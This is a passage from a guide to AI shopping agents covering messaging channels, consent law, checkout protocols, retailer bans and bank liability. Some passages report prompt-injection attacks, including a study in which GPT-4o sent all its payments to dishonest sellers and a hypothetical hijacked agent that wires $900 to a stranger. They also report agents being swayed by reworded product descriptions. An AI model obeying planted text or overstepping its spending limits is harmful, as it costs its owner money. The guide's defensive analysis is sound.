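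Competition authorities objected quickly, because Meta has its own chatbot on WhatsApp. Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December 2025. The European Commission opened a case the same month, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to order temporary access for rivals. Meta responded in March by offering rivals paid access in Europe for 12 months.

Despite the restriction, Instinct's users can reach their personal agents on WhatsApp. But a 12-month offer is a weak basis for a product, so developers should check the current terms in each country before relying on WhatsApp.

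The best protection is a second channel that another company controls. For an agent on iMessage, that means registering for SMS in advance, because the paperwork takes weeks, which is too long to wait if Apple blocks its number. The agent should also tell its owner the backup number early. Otherwise, a text from an unknown number asking for approval to spend $115 will look like a scam.

### Consent and disclosure in the United States

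The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It requires consent before anyone calls or texts a mobile phone using an autodialer or an artificial or recorded voice. People can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. A company that sent 10,000 unlawful messages could owe at least $5 million.

Texts to the agent's owner carry little risk. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited "autodialer" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and an agent that texts a saved number doesn't use one. The owner has also asked for the messages. Marketing texts to other people are riskier because of do-not-call rules and state laws, and carriers have their own consent requirements.

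Calls are more tightly regulated. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice. An agent therefore needs a person's consent to call their mobile, however it dials the number. For marketing calls, the FCC's rules require written consent. The agent must also say at the start which business is responsible for the call, and provide a phone number. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial courts no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the law, so the details may vary between courts.

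These limits cover mobile and home numbers but generally not business landlines, so an agent can phone a shoe shop's landline to ask whether it has a size 10 in stock. But many small shops use mobiles, and an agent may be unable to distinguish those numbers from landlines. California and several other states also require everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording.

The identification rule requires callers to give a business's name, but not to say that the voice is artificial. Some states go further. California bans bots that deceive people online about being artificial in order to sell them something, and Utah requires a business's AI to disclose that it is AI when a consumer clearly asks. The simplest policy is to tell everyone at the start: "I'm an automated assistant calling for Maria Lopez about a pair of shoes." Some shops may hang up, but this avoids having to work out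 which state's law applies.

People can also withdraw their consent, and the law on this can interfere with shopping. The FCC's list of words that count as opting out includes "stop", "end" and "cancel". An owner who texts "cancel" may only want to cancel an order for shoes, but the messaging service may block all the agent's later messages, including the one confirming the cancellation.

Linq rejects messages to people who have opted out. A developer can override this for one message, and Linq keeps a record of each override. If the recipient did want the texts to stop, the override would give them good evidence for a lawsuit. It is safer to ask for a "yes" or "no" reply and keep "cancel" out of the message.

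### The approval message

Linq's chief executive predicts that paying a bill will soon take "two words to an agent", such as "pay rent". That can start the task, but it leaves out the amount, recipient and date. Someone has to fill these in before any money moves, and the owner should see the result.

For the shoes, the message could read:

> Trail House has the Alder Road 4, men's US 10, blue, for $104. With $5 delivery and $6 tax, I would charge $115 to your card ending 4412. It should arrive on Thursday. Returns are free for 30 days if the shoes are unworn. Two shops would not let me check their prices. I'll buy this pair if you reply YES by 6 pm, or you can reply NO to decline.

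The message gives the seller, the exact product and the full price, so the owner doesn't have to guess whether delivery is extra. The returns policy matters because shoes often don't fit. The two shops come from the program's list of skipped pages. The deadline prevents the program from buying the shoes at a changed price if the owner only says yes next week.

The message has 293 characters, which fit into two SMS messages. A single emoji would raise the number of messages to five, because carriers then allow fewer characters in each one. An iMessage card with a button would look better, but Linq can't put text and a card in the same message. If the agent uses a card, the card should show the full price, or the owner might tap the button without reading the terms.

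Ordinary code should handle the reply, for the same reason that it should check the budget. Before the program sends the proposal, it saves the product, the seller and the total. It then follows these rules:

- Accept a yes only from the owner's number, and keep only one proposal open at a time.
- Treat "yes, but in black" as a new request, because the black pair may have a different price.
- Treat silence as a no, even if the owner has read the message.
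- Check the total again just before paying. If it has gone up by even a dollar, send a new proposal.

A text from the owner's number is weak proof of identity, because anyone holding the owner's unlocked phone can text "yes". That risk is acceptable for a $115 pair of shoes that the shop will take back. For a $2,000 flight that the owner can't cancel, the agent should require a stronger check, such as a fingerprint or a passcode.

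## Buying from a shop

The owner has replied YES, so the agent can buy the blue Alder Road 4 from Trail House for $115. Every purchase takes the same six steps, from finding the item to keeping a record. The agent can do them on the shop's website, as a person would, or through a checkout protocol, which is a fixed set of requests and replies that the shop's software and the agent's program both use.

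| Step | On the website | Through a checkout protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Find the item | Opens the product page and picks the size | Sends the code for that shoe, size and colour |
| Check price and stock | Reads them on the page | Receives them as data |
| Fill the cart | Clicks buttons and types the address | Asks the shop to open a checkout |
| Prove authority to pay | Logs in or checks out as the owner | Presents a credential with limits |
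| Pay | Types a card number | Sends a payment token |
| Keep a record | Saves the confirmation page or email | Stores the order data that the shop returns |

### Using the shop's website

The main advantage of the website is that the shop doesn't have to do anything. For example, Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, takes screenshots of the shop's page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for what to do next. Only the browser on the user's own computer contacts the shop, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026).

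Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and asks its owner to confirm sensitive actions. A separate monitoring agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends online, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that Muse pays with a single-use card number from Link, the digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. A thief who copies the number after the purchase can't use it.

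The agent can make a mistake on any page of the checkout, such as accepting a delivery upgrade the shop has pre-selected. Before the agent pays, ordinary code should compare the final page with what the owner approved. Anti-fraud systems may also block the purchase. Some users had trouble completing purchases at Walmart with Muse even though Walmart has a deal with Meta, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026).

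### How the protocols divide the work

Four sets of standards cover different parts of a purchase, with some overlap:

| Standard | Published by | Main question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | What is in the order, and what does it cost? |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, with Shopify and several retailers | What can an agent do at this shop, and how? |
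| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Did the owner agree to this purchase? |
| Agent credentials | Visa, Mastercard | May this agent use this card? |

ACP, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, connects the agent's platform to the shop. The platform sends the shop an item and an address, and the shop replies with the price, tax, delivery options and total. The platform can then change the order, complete it or cancel it. To pay, the platform gets a token from a payment company and passes it to the shop. The token works only at that shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The shop remains the seller and handles delivery and returns.

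Google announced UCP in January 2026. It covers checkout too, along with account linking and what happens after the order. A shop lists the functions it supports in a file at a standard web address, so an agent can discover them by itself. By contrast, OpenAI's staff had to connect each retailer to the company's first checkout individually, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*.

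AP2 provides evidence of the owner's consent through "mandates", which are digitally signed statements. The original version, from September 2025, has three kinds:

- An intent mandate states what the agent may buy while its owner is away, such as "road-running shoes, size 10, under $120".
- A cart mandate records the exact items and total. The shop signs it first, and then the owner does.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the owner was present.

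UCP can carry these mandates, so a shop doesn't have to choose between Google's two protocols.

Visa and Mastercard announced their agent programmes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token that the network can tie to a particular agent and to limits the cardholder sets. Visa later added a protocol for agents to sign their requests to shops, much as Web Bot Auth does for websites. A shop can then accept shopping agents that Visa has approved while still blocking scrapers.

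### A purchase with a $120 limit

Suppose Trail House supports one of the checkout protocols, AP2 mandates and card tokens. The purchase could go like this:

1. The agent's program sends Trail House the code for the blue shoe in men's size 10, and the delivery address.
2. Trail House replies with a signed cart: $104 for the shoes, $5 for delivery and $6 for tax, or $115 in total.
3. The program checks that the product, the shop and the total match the message the owner approved, and that the total is below $120.
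4. The owner confirms the cart with a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone signs it.
5. The payment company issues a token that works only at Trail House, for up to $115, during the next hour.
6. Trail House passes the token to its payment processor, which checks the limits and asks the owner's bank for the money.
7. Trail House returns an order number. The program stores it with the signed cart and the text messages.

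Step 4 is a problem for an agent that gets approval by text, because a texted YES carries no digital signature and so can't sign the cart. The developer can instead send the owner a link to a confirmation screen, or ask the owner to sign an intent mandate with the $120 limit when first assigning the errand. The text would then be an extra check that only the agent's program enforces.

The token's limit should be $115 rather than $120, so that if a shop adds $4 of gift wrapping after the approval, the payment fails and the agent has to ask again. With a $120 limit, the shop could still collect the money.

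Each party sees only part of the purchase:

| Party | Can verify | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | The cart matches the approved message | Trail House will send the right shoes |
| Trail House | The owner signed this cart, and the token is valid | The agent compared prices fairly |
| Payment processor | The shop, the amount and the expiry time | The shoes are the right size |
| Card network and bank | The card, the amount and, with the right credential, the agent | This is the pair the owner wanted |
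| Owner | The receipt matches the message | There was no better pair |

All these checks concern permission, so an order for a poor pair of shoes passes them all if the cart is properly signed. But if the order is wrong, the stored records can help determine who made the mistake.

The checks are weaker on the website. Trail House sees a customer with a card and may not know that an agent is involved, and the bank sees only the shop and the amount. The $120 limit exists only in the agent's program unless the card has its own limit. A developer who uses single-use cards should therefore look for a provider that can cap each card at the approved total.

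### What people use in late 2026

The best-known launch, OpenAI's Instant Checkout, failed. OpenAI introduced it in September 2025 to let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT, and scaled it back the following March. Etsy, one of the first sellers to join, got few sales from it, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through it from November 2025. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers using Instant Checkout were about a third as likely to buy as those who clicked through to Walmart's own site.

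The problem may be smaller than the gap suggests, since people who click through to a shop may already be keener to buy. Instant Checkout also had practical faults. A Walmart executive said customers feared they would receive five separate boxes if they bought items one at a time. The Decoder reports that only about a dozen of Shopify's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools, and that by February OpenAI still had no system for collecting state sales taxes.

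ACP is still in use, with a smaller role. OpenAI extended it to let shops send product catalogues and promotions to ChatGPT, and Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Best Buy and The Home Depot joined, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026). OpenAI and Stripe also plan to support purchases through apps inside ChatGPT, where the retailer controls the checkout. Walmart chose this route and now runs its own assistant, Sparky, in ChatGPT. Customers log in to their Walmart accounts, use one cart across both services and pay through Walmart.

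In November 2026 OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet. It lets Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, pay with tokens, so they never receive the card number. The owner approves each purchase with Face ID. OpenAI offered it first to American Pro subscribers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The design resembles steps 4 and 5 of the shoe purchase, but it is too new to have a useful sales record.

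UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services* reports that Meta has arranged for Muse to buy from Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and that Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. The published partner lists for UCP, AP2 and the card networks' credentials are long. But a company can join a list before it has processed any orders, so buyers should ask for the number of completed purchases.

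The failure of Instant Checkout is weaker evidence about agents than it may seem, because a person still chose each product and confirmed each order. The feature tested whether people like to shop in a chat window, not whether they will hand over a whole errand. Instinct reports making purchases for its users, which suggests that some people will hand over the whole errand.

### How well agents choose

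An agent can complete a checkout correctly and still buy the wrong product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by building a mock online shop and letting agents that can read images choose among its products. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels between trials, which let them measure how much each one affected the agent's choice.

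A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models chose it. All the models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they preferred, so no single spot was best with every agent. The models were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. They generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but price affected some models' choices much more than others'. Two owners who give the same instructions to different agents may therefore get different shoes.

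The researchers also had a second AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the buying agents. Small changes in wording sometimes increased a product's share of sales substantially. This gives sellers a legal and cheap way to influence agents. Filters for prompt injection won't stop it, because the rewritten descriptions contain no instructions.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested agents on both sides of a sale in a simulated market of 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home-repair contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, compared offers and paid. The researchers scored the results by how much the customers valued what they got, minus what they paid.

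The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them the right businesses. They did worse with more realistic searches, and longer lists of results often lowered the score because most agents still contacted only a few businesses. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

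Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the customers with fake credentials, false claims of popularity and planted instructions, known as prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, but GPT-4o sent all its payments to the dishonest businesses when they used prompt injection. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may have different weaknesses. The more lasting lesson is that models differ, so a developer who changes models may also change what the agent buys.

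For the shoe errand, a developer can test for position effects cheaply. Take ten suitable pairs, shuffle them 200 times, and record which position the agent chooses from each time. If position doesn't matter, the top spot should win about 20 times. More than 30 wins would be hard to explain by chance. At 300 tokens per product and $2.50 per million tokens, the input for all 200 runs costs:

200 × 10 × 300 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 = $1.50

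If the test finds a problem, the program can shuffle the products before each choice and remove labels such as "our pick". It can also run the choice three times and, if the answers differ, ask the owner to decide. The program should collect sellers' offers until a deadline before showing any to the model. Otherwise, a seller may win only because its offer arrived first.

### Ora's claims for adapted sites

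Ora, a startup with offices in San Francisco and Tel Aviv, sells a service that makes ordinary websites easier for agents to use. It sends real agents through a company's site, finds where they get stuck, and builds an interface for them without replacing the site. On December 2, 2026, Globes reported that Ora had raised $75 million. Its investors include Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of Perplexity.

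Ora says it has processed more than 10 billion agent transactions. By its account, agents using adapted interfaces complete tasks 170% more often than on pages designed for people, and at 95% lower cost. These are a seller's own figures, and the first implies something surprising. Completing tasks 170% more often means completing 2.7 times as many. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, the success rate on ordinary pages must have been at most:

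100% / 2.7 = 37%

In an experiment by Steiner and colleagues with four simulated shops, agents using a browser got 57% of tasks exactly right, so the largest possible improvement was 75%. NLWeb, the best of the tools designed for agents, raised the rate to 64% and cut the model's cost by about 81%. At least for shops, Ora's claim about cost is easier to believe than its claim about success.

Both claims could still be true of Ora's customers. Its named customers, MongoDB and Vercel, sell software tools, and agents may fail more often at signing up for such tools than at buying shoes. Ora's chief executive, Assaf Elovic, says MongoDB got 270% more sign-ups and product use from agents after adopting the platform, according to dpa-AFX (2026). But agents became much more common during 2026, so some of that growth might have happened anyway.

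An independent test could settle the matter. The tester would choose a varied set of shops and shopping tasks, then randomly send each attempt to either the ordinary site or the adapted one, with the same agent and model. An attempt should count as a success only if the agent orders the right item, to the right address, within the budget. The number of attempts needed on each version is roughly:

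n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average success rate and d is the difference the tester wants to detect. To detect a rise from 57% to 70%, p is 0.635 and d is 0.13, so n is about 220. The tester should use many different tasks, because repeating one task 220 times would mostly measure performance on that task.

The cost of a purchase should include failed attempts. If an attempt costs 52 cents and succeeds 57% of the time, each successful purchase costs 91 cents. A shop should also test a third version with any free or built-in tools it already has, such as those Shopify adds. Ora's product is worth paying for only if it beats that version.

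### Why some shops refuse agents

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, on September 20, 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a message saying an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

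Amazon's central argument is that a company that buys from other businesses on customers' behalf should do so openly and accept a refusal. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, lists its more specific complaints about Muse:

- It doesn't identify itself while browsing.
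- It appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- It collects data from their accounts.
- It bypasses personalised recommendations, so customers may see products that don't suit them.

Meta denies part of this, saying Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. It also argues that a shop that rejects a personal agent is rejecting the customer behind it, VirasoroVirtual reports. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a company identify when an agent is acting for a customer, according to the National Law Review. That would address Amazon's complaint about identification but also make Muse easier to block.

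Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began earlier. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon's customers have a right to choose their own assistant. It also said that Comet stores login details on the user's device, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025).

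Perplexity says Amazon's real motive is advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's adverts, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

Amazon can reply that it follows its own rule. It says it identifies itself when its Buy for Me feature purchases from other companies' sites, and that it lets brands opt out. Security is also a reasonable concern when an outside program can open a customer's order history. But neither point explains why Amazon refuses all agents instead of admitting those that identify themselves and meet a security standard. Walmart and Best Buy have chosen to work with Muse, so a large retailer can evidently accept some agents.

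Other companies object for different reasons. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, objects mostly over price, since it admits only agents whose operators pay for its data licensing programme. Reports in October said that Delta Air Lines didn't let agents book tickets, but its position may have softened. Small (2026) writes in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* that Delta and American have both signalled that agents can book in certain circumstances.

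In November United warned that agents with customers' logins could expose private information, make unintended purchases or spend customers' air miles. It added that a human must confirm at check-in that bags contain no explosives, according to O'Connell, in *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent*. That is a good reason to keep agents out of check-in but a poor one to stop them buying tickets. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave a plainer commercial reason, saying he didn't want another "middleman" between the airline and its customers.

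### The legal position

In the main American case, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued.

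On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order. The main question was who "accesses" Amazon when Comet shops there. Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct the agent, which acts far more independently than a browser.

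The judges sided with Perplexity for three main reasons. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer but never contacted Amazon directly, so the user gained access, not Perplexity. The law is mainly criminal, so courts must read any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's reading, customers might be guilty of a crime for asking an agent to shop.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method. The court considered this harm abstract and thought it equally uncertain how much customers would blame the agent, since they had chosen to use it. According to Perplexity, Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce the risks he described.

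The ruling doesn't settle whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, and it doesn't have to let them in, so technical blocks like the one against Muse can continue. In September the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, she had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant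 on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

The most important detail for an agent's developer is where the agent runs, because the Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on the user's own computer contacting the shop. The court expressly left open what would happen on different facts, so Perplexity's victory may not protect a developer whose agents open Amazon from the developer's own servers.

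The customer also takes a risk, because Amazon's terms bind the account holder, who could lose the account over a purchase their agent made.

### When the shop says no

If a shop won't let the agent buy, the agent can still do most of the errand. It can find the shoes through a search service, check prices wherever it has permission, and send its owner a link to the product page with the size, colour and expected total. The owner then completes the purchase. Small reports that United similarly still lets agents compare its fares and present options, but not pay.

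This takes the owner a minute or two, and the agent doesn't need a password or card. Its main weakness is timing. If the agent finds the last pair in size 10 at midnight, the shoes may be gone by morning.

A developer can turn this into a simple order of preference:

1. Buy through a protocol or an official app if the shop offers one.
2. Use the website if the shop permits agents there, with a single-use card and a check of the final page.
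3. Send the owner a link if the shop forbids agents or its anti-bot system stops the purchase.

If a payment page freezes, the program should look for an order confirmation before it tries to buy the shoes another way. The first order may have gone through, and ordering from another shop would then leave the owner with two pairs.

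## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake

Suppose the order goes through, but the agent has made a mistake. The owner asked for size 10 shoes under $120 and approved a pair from Trail House for $115. Here are three ways the errand could go wrong:

1. The agent orders size 11.
2. The agent buys a different pair for $180, which is $60 over the limit.
3. Text planted on a web page takes control of the agent, which logs in to its owner's bank account and sends $900 to a stranger.

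In the first two cases the agent pays with the owner's credit card. This is what each party would probably do in the United States:

| Party | Size 11 | $180 pair | $900 transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Takes the shoes back if its returns policy allows | The same | Not involved |
| Card issuer | Refunds the charge if the shop sent the wrong item | Treats the charge as authorised | Not involved |
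| Bank | Not involved | Not involved | Refunds the money only if the transfer counts as unauthorised |
| Agent's maker | Pays only if its terms or a court require it | The same | The same |
| Customer | Returns the shoes | Returns the shoes or pays $180 | Loses $900 unless the bank refunds it |

In the first case, if the stored cart lists size 10, Trail House made the mistake and has to correct it. If the cart lists size 11, Trail House sent what the agent ordered, and the owner depends on the shop's 30-day returns policy. In the second case, the shop did nothing wrong, because it never saw the $120 limit.

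An agent's owner can't easily get out of an order by arguing that a program placed it. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Some shops also make the customer's responsibility explicit. Target's customer agreement now treats purchases made through AI agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

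The agent's maker caused all three losses but may be the hardest party to collect from. Backbase's *AI in banking* warns that many consumer agents probably have arbitration clauses, which keep disputes out of court. Backbase sells software to banks, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of other companies' agents. Even without such clauses, though, few owners would put much effort into pursuing a company over $60.

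People in the payments business admit they haven't settled who bears the loss. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan Chase's services for merchants, asked whether an agent could "hallucinate and buy something we didn't tell it to buy". He said it was unclear who would have to fix that, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*. American Express has gone further than most. Its ACE programme aims to verify what the user wanted and extend the company's card protections to agents' purchases, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

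### Wells Fargo's terms

Wells Fargo's new online banking terms took effect on November 24, 2026. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), warns that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The full clause, Section 15, is stricter. According to the National Law Review, it states that customers use agents "at your own risk", every transaction an agent starts counts as authorised, and the bank accepts no duty to monitor agents.

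Much of this extends an older rule about people. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they let use their account, "including those you did not want or intend". Customers stayed responsible until they told the bank to remove the person and the bank had a reasonable chance to act.

The terms are unusual in requiring proof. The customer must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep evidence of having done so, and show it if the bank asks, according to the Swedish business site Realtid. The customer remains responsible until the bank hears that the permission has been withdrawn. If the customer disconnects the agent on Monday, the agent sends $900 on Tuesday and the customer tells the bank on Wednesday, the customer bears the loss under the terms.

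Wells Fargo says it can't always see when customers grant or withdraw an agent's permission, because they can do so outside the bank's systems. That is a fair reason to require notice. But in American Banker, Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised the harder question of what happens if the customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop but carried on anyway.

Changing the bank password guards against that case, because an agent with the old password usually can't log in. An owner who wants to end an agent's access should do four things on the same day:

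1. Change the password and remove any device or app the bank doesn't need to trust.
2. Disconnect the bank in the agent's settings and take a dated screenshot.
3. Tell the bank in a secure message, naming the agent and its maker.
4. Save the bank's reply.

### What the other banks did

The other institutions took different combinations of three measures: blocking agents, warning customers and making customers responsible for the results. All dates are in 2026.

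| Institution | Limits on agents | Warning to customers | Who bears the loss under its terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced a block on October 13; new terms bar outside services from using customers' logins | Chief executive warned of a "liability transfer" | The customer |
| Citi | Stated on October 16 that agents may not log in or transact | November agreement cautions against using them | The customer, even if the agent leaks the login |
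| Bank of America | Said on October 14 that it was limiting agents' access to deposits | Told customers on October 27 never to share a login with an agent | The customer, for activity that results from sharing it |
| PNC | Terms updated November 18 bar agents' transactions unless PNC permits them | In the terms | The customer |
| Charles Schwab | Said on October 16 that it blocks unauthorised agents | None announced | No new terms announced |

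The National Law Review reports that four institutions chose a hard block but names only three: JPMorgan, Schwab and Citi. Sources also disagree on when JPMorgan's new agreement takes effect. The National Law Review gives January 1, 2027, but *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives October 27, and Realtid dates the bank's change of terms to that day. The safer assumption for JPMorgan's customers is that the new terms already apply.

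PNC's two dates are easier to reconcile. Under30CEO's *AI Financial Assistant Risks Shift to You as Banks Rewrite Terms* (2026) dates the update to November 18, and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that the terms take effect in December.

Citi (2026) has the most detailed agreement. It makes the customer responsible when an agent misreads an instruction, takes an unintended action or exceeds its authority, with an exception for rights under "applicable law". If the agent's maker leaks the login, Citi will treat whatever a stranger does with it as authorised. Citi also says it has no duty to investigate whether an action conflicted with the customer's instructions to the agent.

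Citi's agreement is milder than its October statement in that it doesn't forbid customers from using agents. Citi still warns against using them and reserves the right to block them, so an agent's successful login doesn't mean Citi has approved it.

These terms mostly concern agents that log in to a bank's website or app. Citi's clause, for example, covers access through Citi Online and Citi Mobile. An agent that gives Trail House a single-use card number logs in to neither, so the card agreement and the law on card payments matter more for the shoe purchase.

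### Regulation E and bank transfers

A bank can't change its terms to remove consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a 1978 federal law that forbids agreements waiving those rights. Regulation E, which contains the detailed rules, covers electronic transfers from consumers' checking and savings accounts, including debit card payments, but not business accounts.

If someone steals a customer's card or login, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it:

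- Within two business days of learning of the theft, it is at most $50.
- After that, it is at most $500.
- If the customer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, there is no limit on later transfers that a report would have prevented.

The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or longer in some cases, if it returns the money provisionally. It also has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

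But these limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. If the customer gave someone the card or login, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker use their account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given. This is the closest existing rule for an agent that spends $180 instead of $120, and it favours the bank.

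Realtid reports that no court or regulator has decided whether the rule applies to agents. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes a program, but that may not help the customer much. If the agent is only a tool, a bank can argue that the customer started the transfer, just as if they had typed the wrong amount. If the "person" is the company that runs the agent, the customer gave that company the login, so the exception applies.

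The customer's best counterargument is that the exception covers people the customer chose to trust and whose conduct the customer can judge. A malfunctioning program is neither a trusted relative nor a customer making a typing error. A court could accept this argument, but relying on it would be risky.

Here is how Regulation E would probably apply to an agent that has its owner's bank login:

| What happens | Unauthorised? | Main reason |
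|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads its instructions and overspends | Probably not | The owner gave it the login |
| The owner disconnects the agent but doesn't tell the bank, and the agent pays | Probably not | The bank had no notice |
| The agent pays after the owner has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Yes | Notice ends the exception |
| A thief steals the login from the agent's maker | Probably | The owner never gave the thief the login |
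| Planted text makes the agent pay a stranger | Unclear | A stranger caused the payment, but the agent had permission to use the account |

The third row limits Wells Fargo's demand for proof, because Regulation E protects customers against transfers made after they notify the bank, whether or not they kept a screenshot from the agent's settings. The fourth row casts doubt on Citi's clause on leaked logins, which treats a thief's transfers as authorised even though customers can't waive the law's protections.

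The last row describes the $900 transfer. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal gets the login through fraud or robbery, and the owner can argue that hijacking an agent gives a criminal the same power to make transfers by similar means. The bank can reply that the criminal never had the login and that an agent with valid permission made the payment.

Under Wells Fargo's 2025 terms, a transfer that a customer is tricked into making doesn't count as unauthorised, according to La Nación's *Wells Fargo hace un movimiento importante para enviar dinero desde EE.UU* (2025). A bank could make the same argument about a transfer made by an agent that was tricked.

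### Why a credit card is safer

Credit cards come under a separate law, the Truth in Lending Act, and its Regulation Z, which limit the customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a charge isn't unauthorised if the person who made it had "apparent authority", meaning that others could reasonably believe the cardholder had given permission.

In *Martin v. American Express*, a 1978 Alabama case, this worked against the cardholder. Robert Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. The court held that this was not unauthorised use, because Martin had handed over the card voluntarily. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the decision, but the facts closely resemble those of an agent that has a card number and exceeds its $120 limit.

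The second protection applies regardless of who authorised the charge. Cardholders can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that differ from what the shop agreed to deliver. They have to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. If a hijacked agent paid a fake shop and no shoes came, the owner could probably recover the money even if the payment counted as authorised.

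Regulation E gives no such right for a bank transfer. Debit cards offer something similar only through the card networks' own rules. Zelle, which moves money directly between American bank accounts, is even worse for shopping. PNC's *Zelle Terms of Use* tell customers not to buy goods with it and offer no purchase protection for authorised payments. An agent should therefore never pay a shop by Zelle, even for a discount.

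A card dispute won't help with the size 11 shoes if the cart also lists size 11, because the issuer has no reason to take the money back from Trail House. The owner can still return the shoes or ask the agent's maker to pay.

### Regulators and the European contrast

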